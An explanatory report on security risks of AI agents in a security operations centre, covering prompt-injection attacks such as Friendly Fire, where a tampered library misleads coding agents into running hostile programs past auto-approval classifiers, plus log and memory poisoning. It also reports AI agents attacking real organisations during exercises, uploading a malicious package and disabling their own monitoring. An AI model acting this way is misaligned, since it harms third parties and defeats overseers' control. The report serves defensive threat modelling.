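Security teams increasingly ask agents to review outside software for weaknesses before their organisations use it. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated an attack called Friendly Fire, in which the software under review misleads the agent into running a hostile program.

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested standard Linux installations of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5). Both agents ran in modes where a separate AI classifier judges whether a command is safe enough to run without asking the user. Claude Code calls this "auto-mode" and Codex calls it "auto-review".

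The researchers copied geopy, a widely used library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. The documentation now recommended a routine security check that started a hidden program, and other material made that program look like a legitimate part of the project. The researchers then simply asked the agent to perform security testing on the library.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes how this changed the agent's plan. The agent read the documentation to learn how the project worked, as a human reviewer would, and concluded that the recommended check was part of the security testing the user had asked for. The command matched the user's request and appeared to run familiar tools, and the classifier let it through without human approval.

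Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked on the other three models without any changes. They give no success rate and report only that they repeated it "numerous times, with success", so it could work nearly every time or only occasionally. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, or Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injection, neither found any.

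A few weeks earlier, the maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, had made a cruder attempt by adding hidden instructions for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the instructions and stopped, but some other agents did not.

The Hacker News points out several limits to Friendly Fire. Users had to turn on the automatic modes themselves at the time, the commands ran on the host machine without a sandbox, and there were no reports of criminals using the attack. The demonstration also ended once the program had started, so it did not show an intruder gaining further privileges or moving to other machines, though a real attacker would presumably try.

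AI Now contacted both companies and offered to help them reproduce the attack, which falls outside their security disclosure policies. Neither company had responded to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

The researchers concluded that better models cannot remove the flaw, and advise against giving such agents untrusted material. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that he agreed about the models but did not think the attack undermines AI's role in defence. He blamed a common design that lets one process read untrusted data, run commands and reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier to restrain it. Nakajima's results partly support him, since removing the ability to run commands ended the tool misuse. But a reviewing agent that cannot run commands could still wrongly report that a hostile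 library was safe.

### Tests on newer models

One of the limits that The Hacker News described has since weakened. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several individual and team plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August 2026. It remained optional for large organisations at first, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too.

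Anthropic supported the change with a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried each of 72 injection scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded in Codex's auto-review mode and 19.03% with Codex's restrictions removed. Without auto mode, the average success rate against the Claude models was still only 0.09%, so most of their resistance in this test came from the models rather than the classifier.

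The commissioned test used different scenarios from Friendly Fire, and Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5 ran the hostile program in Friendly Fire but resisted every attempt in the commissioned test. Anthropic might have improved Claude Code between the two studies, as the commissioned test used a slightly later version, but a likelier explanation is that the 72 scenarios included nothing quite like a misleading security check. Repeating a scenario ten times also reveals little about attacks outside the set. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all such attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with about 4% of those attacks working.

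Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert harmful actions into records of real coding sessions to see whether the classifier would block them. The classifier missed 12% of these actions at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower, but an attacker would also choose difficult cases.

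Other measurements also show that newer models resist injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers had 15 attempts. Their success rate was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), published less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, reported a targeted attack that ran hostile code in 60 to 80% of a small number of trials. No attack had succeeded against the same model and mode in the commissioned test. The results probably differ because the commissioned test used a fixed set of attacks, while wunderwuzzi was a skilled person looking for a way around one particular defence. A SOC should expect a serious intruder to do the same.

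Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, noted that this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker. Claude declined to run a program the attacker had supplied and wrote its own code instead, but the attacker had prepared the environment where that code ran. A filter that looked for planted instructions would have found none. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

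## Credentials, sensitive data and suppliers

An intruder can also exploit an AI tool by stealing the logins it uses or the data it collects, without deceiving its model. The example firm's tool reads logs from across the company and can isolate machines, so its account may be as useful to an intruder as a senior administrator's. Companies usually watch administrators' accounts closely, but they often introduce AI tools as trials and give them less attention. Patel describes pilot projects that give an agent read access to every log and case, plus some write access "just for testing". Six months later, the agent still has those rights, and daily work depends on it.

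Such access can cause trouble even without an attacker. At a large financial firm, which Patel does not name, an "AI analyst" searched human resources and payroll data during a phishing investigation to gather full context about an employee. Nobody had approved the searches, and the firm found out about them only through an audit. An intruder in control of the tool could have run the same searches.

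### What the tool holds

A program usually logs in to a service account with a password, a key or an access token, which is a string of characters used in place of a password. Anyone with a copy of a token can often use it until it expires. The table lists what a tool like the example firm's may hold and whether the firm could replace it after a theft.

| What the tool holds | What an intruder gains | Can the firm replace it? |
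|---|---|---|
| Service accounts | Searches across the firm's logs and, if the account allows it, the power to isolate machines or disable users | Yes, with new passwords or keys |
| Access tokens | The access of whichever user or program the token belongs to, often without a login prompt | Yes, by cancelling them |
| Logs with personal data | Names, messages and working habits, which help with phishing or blackmail | No |
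| Network details | A map of the firm's machines, their software and the people who run them | Only slowly |
| Detection rules | Knowledge of what raises an alert and what does not | Yes, but with a lot of work |
| Records of open incidents | Advance warning of what the SOC has noticed and plans to do | No |

Detection rules and incident records can help an intruder evade the firm's defences, though they are easy to undervalue because they don't grant access by themselves. An intruder who knew that the firm had a rule to detect documents that start command-line programs would start the program another way. One who could read the open incident about the employee's laptop would know to move to another machine before the analysts isolated the laptop.

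Permission to edit detection rules is even more dangerous. Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.12, 9.2.6, 9.3.1 Security Update (ESA-2026-19)* describes a flaw in Kibana, the interface to Elastic's SIEM. Users who could manage detection rules could add automatic responses to them, such as isolating a machine or stopping a program, without permission to take those actions. Elastic rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10. Patel reports that some teams let AI agents update rules directly. Although the flaw was not in an AI feature, anyone who stole such an agent's login could have exploited it.

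Misuse of an agent's account is also hard to recognise. According to Patel, many organisations do not record whether a person took an action, the AI suggested it or the AI carried it out alone. If the example firm's tool isolated a server at night, the log might name only the tool's service account, and investigators could not tell whether the order came from an analyst, the agent or a thief. Common login standards are part of the problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an AI industry body, explains that they assume predictable software and a single identity behind each login. But a SOC agent may work for several analysts in an hour and on its own for the rest of the night.

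### Access tokens in Splunk's logs

Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, disclosed a flaw of this kind (CVE-2026-20205) on 15 April 2026. Its MCP Server app lets AI tools query the SIEM through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. Versions before 1.0.3 exposed users' session and authorisation tokens in readable form in an internal log (Splunk, 2026).

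Splunk rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or "High", on the standard severity scale. An attacker could exploit it over a network with little effort and no help from a victim, and could do serious damage. The score is not higher because the attacker would already need high privileges. By default, only administrators can read the internal log.

The flaw matters even though an administrator already has wide access, because a dishonest administrator, or an intruder using the administrator's account, could use a colleague's token to act under the colleague's name. An AI agent with permission to search the internal log could also have found the tokens and sent them to its model with the other search results.

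SentinelOne, a security company, advises customers to install version 1.0.3, restrict the internal log to administrators and remove the app's administrative rights from anyone who doesn't need them. It also tells them to replace every token that the log may have exposed, because the new version only stops the app from logging more tokens. A thief who had copied the old ones could use them until they expired or the customer cancelled them.

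### A log record's route to a model provider

Many tools send their prompts to a model that another company runs. Suppose the example firm's tool does so when it investigates the attachment. The laptop's log record contains the employee's name, the machine's name and internal address, and the full command that the document started. The table shows what happens to that record in a typical arrangement, though the details depend on the product and the contract.

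| Place | What it may keep | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's SIEM | The original record | Analysts, administrators and the tool's service account |
| The AI tool | The prompt, which includes the record, and the analyst's questions | The tool's users and, if the vendor hosts it, some of the vendor's staff |
| The model provider | The prompt and the answer | Staff who look into faults or abuse, and possibly subcontractors |
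| The firm's ticketing system | The answer, which may quote the record | Everyone with access to the ticket |

The last step is easy to forget because the data is back inside the firm. But more people can usually read tickets than search the SIEM, so a summary may show a colleague details that the firm had deliberately kept from them. The payroll data in Patel's example could have spread this way.

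An agent also sends far more data than an analyst would paste into a chatbot. If it used 20 log records to investigate each of the example firm's 10,000 daily alerts, it would send the provider 200,000 records a day. The tool can reduce this exposure by replacing names and addresses with stand-ins such as "user 17" and restoring the real ones when the answer comes back. This masking works best for fields with a predictable format. A masking rule could easily miss a password in the middle of a command. Masking can also hide a clue, such as the fact that "user 17" is the head of finance.

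The masking software can itself have flaws. Elastic's AI Assistant lets customers write custom anonymisation rules, which search for patterns in the text. Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.11, 9.2.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-14)* describes how some pattern searches could take so long that they disrupted the whole service. The flaw scored 4.9 for severity and did not expose any data, but Elastic told customers who could not upgrade to turn off all their custom rules. Those customers had to choose between leaving the service open to disruption by a privileged user and presumably hiding less of their data from the model.

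A provider normally serves many customers from shared systems and relies on software to keep their data apart, so a mistake in that software could show one customer's records to another. Two further flaws in Elastic's assistant illustrate this kind of mistake, although neither is a known leak between companies. Elastic's *Kibana 8.16.3, 8.17.2 Security Update (ESA-2026-51)* classes the first as a bypass "through user-controlled key", meaning that the software fetches whichever record a user requests by its identifier without properly checking that the user may have it. The second, described in Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.21, 9.4.6, 9.5.2 Security Update (ESA-2026-142)*, affected only organisations with more than one login system. Elastic rated both at 4.2, and upgrading was the only remedy it offered.

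Data might also leak between customers through shared storage. In 2025, IBM researchers broke out of a coding agent's container and reached copies of other subscribers' code. If a provider trained a model on its customers' prompts, the model might also repeat parts of them to someone else. A customer can forbid such training in the contract but has little means of checking. The frequency of such leaks is hard to estimate because the affected customers would often have no way of noticing them.

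### Connectors, retrieved documents and updates

A connector is software that links a model to another system. MCP gives connectors a common format, so the example firm could link its tool to a new ticketing system without writing much code. The common format also makes it just as easy to add a connector from a supplier the firm knows little about.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised connector can run hostile code and that its results go straight into the text the model reads. Whoever controls the connector can therefore attempt prompt injection without first getting text into a log. MCP lets users limit what a connector may do, but the Forum warns that this protection depends on how carefully developers implement it. Splunk's flaw is an example, since the app's own logging exposed the tokens and the MCP standard was not at fault.

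Connectors can also complete what the Forum's brief calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A SOC tool needs the first two to do its job, and it may gain the third from an ordinary connector, such as one that looks up suspicious web addresses. An attacker who could mislead the agent might get it to send out stolen data simply by requesting an address on the attacker's server with the data written into it.

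Some AI developers maintain directories of vetted tools, which should keep out the crudest fakes. But customers can usually add tools from outside these directories, and a later update may make a vetted connector unsafe.

Documents that a tool retrieves from the firm's own systems can also be harmful. An agent may search old tickets, written procedures or its own notes for similar cases. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, examined OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that reads its own logs when fixing a fault. Strangers could insert nearly 15 KB of text, or roughly 2,500 words, into those logs through web requests. The test confirmed that outsiders could get text into the logs, but it did not show that this text could control the agent, because OpenClaw recognised it and refused to act on it. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw before Kerkhofs published.

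A SOC's tickets could store hostile text in a similar way. If an analyst copies an attacker's email into a ticket, an agent might find it months later, when it would look like part of the firm's own records. Lessons that an agent saves are a more direct risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false memory entry long after the original source has gone. Microsoft's triage agent stores analysts' corrections for later use, so an intruder with an analyst's login might be able to make it treat a hostile sender as safe.

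Updates can change a tool that a firm has already tested. The provider may replace the model, or the vendor may rewrite the prompt, without changing the product's name. In the attack-investigation tests by Anand and colleagues, a new prompt could improve one model's performance and worsen another's, so earlier accuracy results may not hold after an update. An update can also change what a tool does without asking permission, as when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of Claude Code. But a firm that refused all updates would still be running the version of Splunk's app that exposed tokens. It is sensible to install security fixes quickly and repeat the accuracy tests afterwards, though this takes staff time that firms may not have planned for.

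### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the exchange's own AI tools contributed to the theft. According to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea has denied the accusation.

Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October traced the theft to an engineer's laptop, from which the attackers had reached a service that could submit withdrawals. A fuller report on 3 November described five months of preparation. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials,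 but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and with whom. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and sent him a coding test that contained malware.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that on 20 October the attackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

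Constantin does not explain what Binance used the tool for, what access it had or how the attackers exploited it. Neither does Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Neither describes it as a security tool, so the theft is evidence about powerful internal tools in general, not evidence that AI failed in cyber defence.

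AI was also not the only cause of the loss. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, notes that the first engineer had wanted to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on the advertisement. But the infection on his computer came from the fake Homebrew, and Binance caught it. The steps that didn't involve the AI tool included reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. Segal says of these steps that "None of it required a model". The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they might well have reached his colleagues without the AI tool.

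Still, the case suggests to a SOC that an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use any internal tool the employee has access to. If the example firm's AI tool does whatever a logged-in analyst asks, but acts through a service account with wider rights than the analyst's, one infected laptop could give an intruder those wider rights. The June infection also shows that new credentials do not undo a theft of information. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials after the October theft. The company had taken similar precautions in June, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the wallet team.

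### Running a model in-house or using a provider

A firm that runs the model on its own computers does not have to send its logs to a model provider. This helps organisations with secret or legally protected data, but it removes only one copy of that data. The SIEM, the AI tool and the tickets still hold copies, and an attacker could still take over the service account or misuse a connector.

Firms that keep data private by running a model in-house usually have to use one that its developer has published for download. The evidence partly supports the common assumption that these models are worse than those available only from providers. In *LogJack*, the two Claude models, which are provider-only, issued the fewest dangerous commands, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another provider-only model, did worse than three of the four downloadable ones. In Nakajima's forensic tests, the downloadable gpt-oss-120B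 hid evidence about as often overall as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A firm should therefore compare specific models, and all of those tested here have newer rivals.

The software around the model may matter more than where the model runs. Tsegai and colleagues' three-part system, for example, missed far fewer real alerts than simpler designs that used the same model. A firm with good engineers might get better results from a modest in-house model than from a stronger one in a poorly designed product.

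Upkeep is generally easier with a provider. Elastic fixed all four of its flaws in its fully hosted service before announcing them, while customers who ran the software themselves had to install the fixes. A firm with its own model would also have to maintain the hardware and the software that runs it. But it could keep using the exact model it had tested, whereas a provider may withdraw a model when it chooses. At 11 cents an alert, the figure for Tsegai and colleagues' system, triage would cost the example firm about $400,000 a year. The same sum might pay for suitable hardware, but probably not for many specialists to look after it as well.

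A firm can also divide the work, as Zhao and colleagues' system does by sorting alerts with a cloud model and grading them in-house. The firm must then decide how much of each alert the cloud model needs. If the tool sends the whole record, the provider still receives the names, addresses and commands in it.

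## Harm without an attacker: wrong decisions, unauthorised actions and overreliance

The example firm's AI tool can also do damage when nobody has misled it or stolen its credentials. It may close an alert about a real attack, isolate a healthy machine, or act outside its assigned task. The firm would notice some of these failures much sooner than others. Staff would complain within minutes if their computers lost network access, but a wrongly closed alert wouldn't disrupt anyone's work, and an unauthorised search might be discovered only in an audit.

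### Closing a real alert

If the tool wrongly closes the alert about the employee's attachment as harmless, the laptop stays connected, and the intruder has time to collect passwords and move to other machines. Later steps in the intrusion may raise new alerts, but an agent that searches old tickets will find the laptop's strange connection recorded as harmless and may close the next alert partly for that reason.

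SOC staff seem to worry more about missed attacks than they used to. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners' views on language models, contrasts its participants' fear of missed attacks with the complaints about false alarms in earlier research. One participant wanted developers to tune models to lean towards false positives. That is sensible for a tool that only sorts alerts, since a false alarm takes an analyst about five minutes to deal with, but much less so for a tool that isolates machines. A firm that uses one tool for both jobs therefore needs a separate, stricter threshold for isolation.

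### Containing a healthy system

If the firm's tool isolated the machine behind every alert it flagged, it could cut off 199 healthy machines a day, one for each false alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the harm from each mistake depends on the machine. Isolating a laptop stops one person's work, whereas isolating a server that checks staff logins could lock out much of the firm, possibly including the analysts who would have to reverse the decision.

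An automated tool can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone understands what went wrong. If the IT department sent 500 employees a document containing a script, the tool might treat it as malicious and isolate all 500 laptops while an analyst was still reading the first complaint.

For years, mail filters have automatically blocked legitimate material, and four errors in Microsoft's Exchange Online email service show how long a correction can take. The table draws on IBTimes UK's *What Is Phishing?* for the 2024 case, TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* and BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) for the two in 2025, and Microsoft's service notice *EX1227432* (2026) for the latest.

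| Start | Legitimate mail affected | Duration | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Messages mistaken for phishing | More than two weeks | A change to phishing detection that misjudged mail because of domain creation dates |
| 22 April 2025 | Adobe messages marked as spam | 50 hours | A machine-learning model that found them similar to spam |
| 25 April 2025 | Gmail messages marked as spam | About a week | A machine-learning model |
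| 5 February 2026 | Messages quarantined as phishing | Seven and a half days | An updated rule for web addresses |

The scale of these errors is unclear. Microsoft's notice refers only to "some users" and does not give the number of messages affected. It attributes the 2026 error to a rule, which shows that a filter can block legitimate mail for a week without using machine learning. In all four cases the fault lay in a service that many organisations share, and customers could do little to correct it.

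Microsoft eventually delivered the messages it had quarantined in February 2026. A late email can cause harm, but most of that harm usually ends when the email arrives. Isolating a server can do more lasting harm, because reconnecting it does not recover the orders that customers failed to place while it was offline.

### Acting beyond the task

An agent investigating malware on one laptop might find a saved password and use it, without approval, to search a colleague's computer for the same malware. The search could help, but in the logs it would look much like an intruder moving between machines. Analysts would have to investigate their own tool, and any changes the agent made to files on the second computer might spoil evidence.

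The most detailed account of AI agents exceeding their task comes from attack exercises, not defensive work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. They had internet access, although their prompts stated that they did not.

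Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the configuration error that left the internet connection open to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that supplied the exercises. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the exercises, could have exposed the problem. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products. At the time, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models.

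It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but by September it also faulted the models for recklessness and for "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, and attacked it in four runs. In one run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed this part of the run with changes to what the model read. Without a clear cue about permission, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. With a banner stating that access was not permitted, this fell to 23%, and nearly all of those actions were read-only. With an explicit note from the operator, it fell to zero. A clear statement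 of scope would probably have prevented most of the harm in this case.

The prompt is harder to blame in the case of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as simulated. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Adding signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so but hardly changed its behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that it was real stopped the model from uploading the package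 by that route.

In the other two incidents, the outcome depended on both the model's behaviour and the configuration. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration error had left it with no working way to quit, and it then broke into somebody else's machine.

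Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions and no goal beyond completing the exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. A SOC agent works under different conditions, so these models' rates of misconduct are a poor estimate of its own. But SOCs also run exercises, and a firm could easily tell its agent that it was on a test network when that network was connected to live systems.

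In one of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. The reminder came in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so an instruction given at the start might stay effective for longer. I would still not rely on a sentence in a prompt to restrain an agent throughout a long investigation, such as one that runs overnight.

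Later models do better, but still not reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet. Unrequested actions also occur outside attack exercises. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring during routine coding work.

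Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the original incidents. One kind of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. An analyst who judges an agent's actions by reading its explanation could make the same mistake.

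### Why analysts accept wrong advice

In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy server. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not point out, such as an attack missing from its summary.

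People over-rely on AI partly because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A SOC tool can easily create the same problem, since accepting its verdict may take one click while rejecting it means investigating manually.

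Evidence from security analysts is thinner. The best field study is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), based on 14 months in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as first-tier analysts and built an agent with read-only access to data that gathered evidence and drafted reports. For the last four months, experienced colleagues could choose to use it on live alerts. They reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, compared with their own estimates of how long manual work took.

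A 90% reuse rate could mean that the tool was very good or that analysts had stopped checking its reports. The researchers attribute the rate to the reports being easy to verify. The agent set out its evidence in the format that analysts already used, and a later version added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. This fits earlier findings, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, that explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone. However, analysts could still paste such reports into tickets unchecked, and the reuse rate alone does not show whether they did.

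Analysts also trusted the agent more as they adapted its instructions to their own habits. Some of that trust may have been justified, because the agent became better suited to their work. But analysts could also find a report more reliable simply because it used their preferred layout, even if it was no more accurate.

Rajhans (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives, with advice from an AI system. Each participant saw four styles of explanation for the advice, each on four alerts.

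| Explanation shown with the advice | Correct decisions | Average time per alert | Decisions changed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 19% |
| Confidence level, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 23% |

Written reasons produced the fastest decisions, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. This is a concern because language models write fluent prose by default. However, each percentage for correct decisions is based on only 96 answers. The study also had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the advice helped.

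Neither study reports analysts' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, which is needed to measure automation bias. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* leaves to future work a related experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how AI advice affected pathology experts, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples first alone and then with the advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with advice, the expert's estimate crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. On this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good, because these switches corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones.

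The study found automation bias in about 7% of assessments (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make experts switch from a correct judgement to a wrong one more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger. Tissue samples are very different from security alerts, so I would not apply the 7% to a SOC. Still, the result suggests that experts can abandon correct judgements even when they made them before seeing the advice.

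### A thousand approvals in a shift

Many organisations say that their AI acts only with human approval. The protection this gives depends partly on how many decisions each person has to approve. An analyst who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift has 28.8 seconds for each, without a break. A proper check takes five minutes, so the analyst could properly review only 96 decisions in that shift.

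Rajhans's participants reached their decisions in less than 28.8 seconds, but even with the most successful style of explanation they got 18% of their answers wrong. They also had the relevant details on one screen, whereas an analyst who wanted to verify a claim in the SIEM could spend the 28.8 seconds just writing the query.

The errors are also rare. The example firm's tool closes about 9,750 alerts a day, of which 2.5 are real. An analyst who approved 1,000 closures per shift would see a wrong one about once every four shifts, and so would get little practice at noticing mistakes. Reviewing every closure at this speed would take nearly 80 hours of work a day. If the analysts caught half the mistakes, which seems optimistic, the firm would recover between one and two real alerts a day.

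The firm could instead require approval only for the 247 alerts that the tool flags, which three analysts can check properly in a day. This is a reasonable check on wrongful isolation, but it would not catch real alerts that the tool closes. Approval also works only if the agent requests it, so it would not have stopped an agent from running an extra search that its account already allowed.

A short review can be more useful when the assistant cites its evidence. According to American Banker, Gupta and Mittal required their assistant to support every claim with specific evidence, a rule they called "no citations, no trust". A reviewer can quickly open a cited log record, but cannot tell from the citation which other records the assistant ignored. In research cited by Banstola and colleagues, 18 analysts worked with AI summaries of 50 real incidents, and summaries written without human help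 often left out critical details.

### Skill loss and tired analysts

Analysts who check a tool's conclusions get less practice at reaching their own. Researchers do not seem to have measured this directly in security work. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of other office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. If that also holds in a SOC, analysts may be slow to notice their skills declining.

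The tool would have mixed effects on analysts' practice. At five minutes per alert, an analyst at the example firm taking alerts at random would see a real attack about once every two days. With the tool filtering the queue, three analysts would share about 47 alerts about real attacks a day, or about 16 each. They would see far more attacks but far fewer of the ordinary events that teach people what normal activity looks like. They would also see almost none of the attacks that the tool tends to miss, so their skills might weaken most where the tool needed correcting.

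Newcomers are probably at greater risk than experts. Most analysts in Banstola and colleagues' SOC were students, who learned the job by working there for one or two years. But the researchers offered their agent only to experienced analysts, so the study cannot show how well a newcomer would learn triage if an agent drafted every report from the first day.

People without AI also miss attacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites studies in which large numbers of poor-quality alerts tired analysts and impaired their decisions. Many alerts never reach an analyst. If the example firm had no tool and left a random half of its alerts unread, it would miss 25 of its 50 real alerts a day, compared with 2.5 with the tool, even if its analysts judged every alert they read correctly.

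This argument is strong only if the tool is good. The best of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40.4% of real alerts, which would be about 20 a day at the example firm. Leaving a random half of the queue unread would be only slightly worse. A sensible team that could read only half would start with the most serious alerts, so it might well miss fewer than 20.

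Human and machine mistakes also follow different patterns. A tool that misjudges one kind of attack may misjudge it every time, whereas a colleague may catch an alert that a tired analyst missed an hour earlier. A tool can wrongly isolate 500 laptops in a few minutes, much faster than an analyst would.

The comparison also assumes that the tool is working. If the firm cut its triage team to the three analysts needed for flagged alerts, and the model provider then had an outage, they could properly check only 288 of the day's 10,000 alerts. They would have to choose which ones themselves, and by then they might be out of practice at doing so.

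## Identifying the threats to a tool before deployment

The example firm can look for many of these problems before it connects the tool to live systems. Security teams do this through threat modelling, a structured review of a design to find how someone could attack the system and how it could fail on its own. The team diagrams how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries. It then lists what it must protect, names possible attackers and the access each has, and asks what could go wrong at each boundary.

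### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram usually contains outside parties, processes that handle data, stores that keep it, and the flows that connect them. Even a modest system can need a large diagram. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) modelled a business system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports, and their diagram had 27 data flows. The table describes the example firm's tool much more briefly, following the alert about the employee's attachment from the laptop to the order that isolates that laptop.

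| Data flow | What passes along it | Why it crosses a trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside sender to laptop | The email and its attachment | Anyone can send them |
| 2. Laptop to SIEM | Log records, including the attachment's name | An intruder who controls the laptop can falsify its records |
| 3. SIEM to AI tool | The alert and the results of searches | Text from outsiders reaches a program that can act |
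| 4. AI tool to model provider and back | The prompt, then a verdict or a request to use a tool | Data leaves the firm, and the answer comes from a system the firm does not control |
| 5. AI tool to EDR | The order to isolate the laptop | The model's output changes a real machine |
| 6. AI tool to ticketing system and analysts | The label and summary | People rely on an account they did not write |

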